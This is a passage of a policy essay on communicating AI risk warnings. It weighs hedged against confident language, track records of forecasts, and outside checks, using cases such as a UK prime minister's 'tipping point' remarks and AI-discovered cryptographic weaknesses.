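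|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | None for loss of control | Possible progress up to 2030 | Given for each path | Little, since the paths run from slowdown to acceleration |
| De Zoete and Burnikell, letter | "Highly uncertain" | None | "On the current course" | No stated test |
| Prime Minister's Office, on AI that builds itself | None | None | None | No stated test |
| OpenAI, on Astra | Not needed for a present ability | Now | Set out in its framework | Outside tests that fail to find the ability |
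| METR, on Anthropic's progress | "Likely" | Compared with 2024–25 | Partly redacted | The full data |
| Anthropic, July | Not needed for a present finding | Now | Named algorithms | An attack that fails when others run it |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December | None | "Not immediate" | None | No public test |

Unlike statements about what AI can do now, which are usually specific and testable, statements about future danger rarely make claims that could be proved wrong. They are also the ones people will later remember as false alarms.

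### How a hedge gets lost

Caution can quickly disappear when a warning is repeated, as happened with the November letter. Andy Burnham read de Zoete and Burnikell's hedged conclusion to MPs and said he did not want to alarm anybody, according to the transcript in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). That same afternoon, his office quoted him as saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". ABC News then left out "approaching" in its headline, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The letter came out within minutes of the press release, so journalists could have used its wording.

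The letter did make some firm statements. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its claim that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. This claim is more useful than the one about tipping points because a critic could refute it by producing such a method, but it received less attention.

Burnham was also inconsistent about the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. He told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, then said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His office's press release said only that investigations were continuing and that the evidence suggested AI tools. If investigators find that the attackers used ordinary software, the Prime Minister's confirmation will have been wrong, though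 the press release will still be accurate.

He also said the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This is the best evidence in his remarks because it concerns events that have happened. But he did not give the numbers, and organisations may have become more likely to report AI use after months of publicity. The agency could settle this by publishing monthly counts and the rule it uses to classify attacks as AI-assisted.

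### Warning about a danger without describing it

Anthropic and OpenAI had a good reason to be vague in the cryptography case, since a detailed warning could help attackers. They said that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American government's new post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

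*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week of announcements about encryption. On Monday Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on cryptographic standards built for the quantum era, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades because of other discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed to it. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity firms soared. A US official eventually said that people didn't have to hoard food.

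Both official messages could be right. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt it later. A secret that must stay safe for ten years is therefore at risk today, but a card payment made this afternoon is not. The agencies could have avoided much of the confusion by explaining this in one statement, with examples of who needed to act first. When researchers showed warnings about fires, riots and dam failures to 579 people in Sacramento, California, naming the hazard and its signs improved their understanding and their opinion of the organisation.

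The December warning also has the same weakness as the year 2000 computer repairs. If organisations replace their encryption and nothing happens, the public won't know whether the companies prevented a disaster or exaggerated one. The companies could prepare for that now by publishing a digital fingerprint of their full findings, a short code that anyone with the document can compute but nobody can use to reconstruct it. Once the upgrades are complete, they could release the findings, let outsiders check them against the fingerprint for alterations, and then run the attack on a retired system to show that it works.

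Outsiders can check some attacks more easily than others. In July, a cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), explained that a complete attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A method that only speeds up an attack is much harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof needs human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

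### What the evidence recommends

**Giving a number with a range** is the advice with the best support. People who heard that a vaccine figure was uncertain lost less trust when it proved wrong, and giving a range barely reduced trust at the start. Those experiments mostly concerned reassurances, but Caviola and colleagues tested warnings. When a risk did not occur, people found the person who had warned of it more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had included how likely it was. Listeners can also use a number to judge whether the danger justifies acting. They cannot do that with "highly uncertain", which resembles the vague caveat that reduced trust the most in experiments.

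The evidence for including dates in warnings is weaker. Dates let readers check a warning, but Menon and Zhang's survey gives forecasters no reason to shorten a timeline for effect. The Five Eyes alliance's cyber warning of June 2026 gave a timeframe of months. In late August, more than 100 companies said that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A date such as "by March 2027" would have let readers see whether the second warning extended the first deadline or repeated it.

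**Warnings should keep scenarios separate from forecasts.** The evidence comes from case histories, which are weaker than experiments but consistent with one another. The Treasury's "shock" scenario came to be treated as a flat prediction in 2016, news coverage focused on the Bank's gloomier path in 2022, and many readers will probably judge *AI 2027* by its title. Anyone who publishes a scenario should state its probability next to it, or say that they have no estimate, and should keep the worst scenario out of the headline.

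**Governments, labs and safety institutes should publish a record of their past warnings, including the ones that came true.** The record is most useful if it contains many short-term forecasts. Suppose an institute gives each of 20 separate developments a 30% chance of happening in the coming year. Such developments happen 30% of the time if the institute is sound and 10% of the time if it is alarmist. A listener who starts out 50% sure that the institute is sound should become 96% sure if six of them happen, which is typical for a sound institute, but only 9% sure if two happen, which is typical for an alarmist one. She would learn far less from a single ten-year warning. In practice, she would also learn less from the 20 forecasts than this calculation implies, since many AI forecasts depend on the same rate of progress and tend to fail together.

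A record is less certain to raise trust. In the Bundesbank survey, learning the ECB's record raised trust only slightly and briefly. The stronger argument for a record is that it helps decision-makers tell good forecasters from bad ones. It also makes it harder for opponents to list only the failures.

**Warners can admit a miss and explain what changes as a result.** McMahon and Rholes's fictional central bank regained some credibility when it admitted a miss and gave a new outlook, but they did not test how soon the admission should come. The IPCC resisted criticism of its glacier claim for two months, which suggests that delay gives critics a second grievance, though this is only one case. Warners can also tell people in advance that their advice may change. The title of *Brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* (2021) suggests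 that this can offset the harm when the advice does change.

**Governments, labs and safety institutes should claim credit for averting harm only when they have evidence.** Nobody has tested how such claims affect trust, so this advice rests on how hard it is to tell an averted event from a false alarm. Burnham told MPs that officials had rehearsed for the attack on the benefits department and that taking services offline protected people's data. The expert review he ordered could show whether the attackers were in a position to steal data when the services were taken offline. Until the review reports, he can properly say only that there is "no evidence that data has been taken".

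**People without a commercial interest should check company claims.** Critics of AI warnings complain about the speakers' motives at least as often as about their accuracy, and outside checks address motives directly. The evidence that outside checks raise trust is mixed, because in the few relevant studies readers sometimes preferred scientists to disclose their own doubts. But outside checks can improve the claims themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In its private report, the company gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

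The public also needs to be able to see that an outside check has taken place. White accepted that the redactions in METR's report made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off between openness and the risk of helping other AI developers. Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day that confidential material could still go to a parliamentary committee, and asked for the full report by 11 December. Sharing the report with a committee is a reasonable compromise, because MPs could not repeat the secret figures but, with expert help, could tell the public whether the figures support the conclusion.

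### Different rules for different speakers

Governments reach the widest audience but carry the most political baggage. They are also the most likely to present a conditional warning as a promise, as the Treasury's ministers did. A minister who passes on an institute's warning should therefore use its wording, put the estimate in the first sentence of the press release and let the experts answer questions. Agencies should agree on one message before any of them publishes, which American agencies failed to do in December.

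Presenting the warning jointly with political opponents would also help. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited the Conservative Rishi Sunak with founding the AI Security Institute and called the institute a "global asset". Marks and colleagues found that people trust advisers who share their politics even on unrelated subjects, so a joint appearance might reach voters whom neither politician could persuade alone. That inference is drawn from a game about coloured shapes, however, and a hostile voter might conclude that both parties were part of a deception.

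AI companies have the opposite problem. They know most about their models, but they stand to gain from appearing powerful, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares while they issued some of their starkest warnings. Companies will be most believable when they give something up to act on a warning. Holding back some of Astra's abilities meant giving up possible sales, at least for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Outsiders can learn more about how seriously the companies take the weaknesses from that deadline than from strong language, and they can check whether the companies meet it. A company should also publish its central estimate instead of the most convenient true statement about it.

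Safety institutes don't sell AI, but the public may see them as more government officials. They can distance themselves somewhat from ministers by publishing on fixed dates, regardless of what the government wants to announce. They should also separate their measurements from their opinions. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Later tests can confirm or refute this, and a good record on such estimates would give the public some reason to trust the institute's judgement on larger questions.

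A warning from the institute might then read as follows, with invented figures:

> We estimate a 20% to 40% chance that a company will train a leading AI model by the end of 2028 with no human making the research decisions. We assume that computing power keeps growing and that no government restricts such work. We will lower our estimate if AI is not doing a larger share of the companies' research by December 2027. We know of no method that would reliably keep such a model under control.

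This wording is longer than "tipping point", and no newspaper would print all of it. But a journalist could shorten it to "up to 40% chance by 2028" without making it false, and everyone would know when to check it. The institute would also have to publish the revision in December 2027, even if the revision was embarrassing.

### Would anybody act on a hedged warning?

Some people who campaign about AI risk think this much caution would make their campaign fail. They argue that politicians act on urgent, confident language, and that a movement that qualifies every sentence will lose to one that doesn't. Some evidence supports them. People believed a claim about hurricanes less when it was stated with uncertainty, and Americans were sometimes more willing to support COVID-19 policies when they weren't told how uncertain the projections were.

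A made-up example shows when the campaigners would be right. Suppose a confident warning persuades 40% of people to act, but each false alarm halves that share. A hedged warning persuades 30%, but each false alarm cuts that share by a tenth.

| False alarms in a row | Confident warnings, total response | Hedged warnings, total response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 57 |
| 3 | 70 | 81 |

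The confident speaker does better for the first two warnings and worse from the third onward. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, so the switch could come earlier or later. Still, the comparison suggests that a campaigner who expects one chance to change a law has an incentive to overstate, while an institute that will issue warnings for decades does not. The campaigner's false alarm may also weaken the response to the institute's next warning, a loss the campaigner doesn't bear.

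Contrary to the objection, officials can also be uncertain about a danger and still be sure what to do about it. Weather forecasters can give a 30% chance of frost and advise councils to salt the roads, and students in the icy-road game made better decisions when they saw the probability beside the advice. The NSA was similarly firm that it wanted an immediate move to new encryption. Eight large technology companies backed it that day, even though the government said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Some of those companies had seen the evidence privately, so their response doesn't prove that the public would react the same way, but it does show that officials can issue an urgent warning without predicting that disaster is about to happen.
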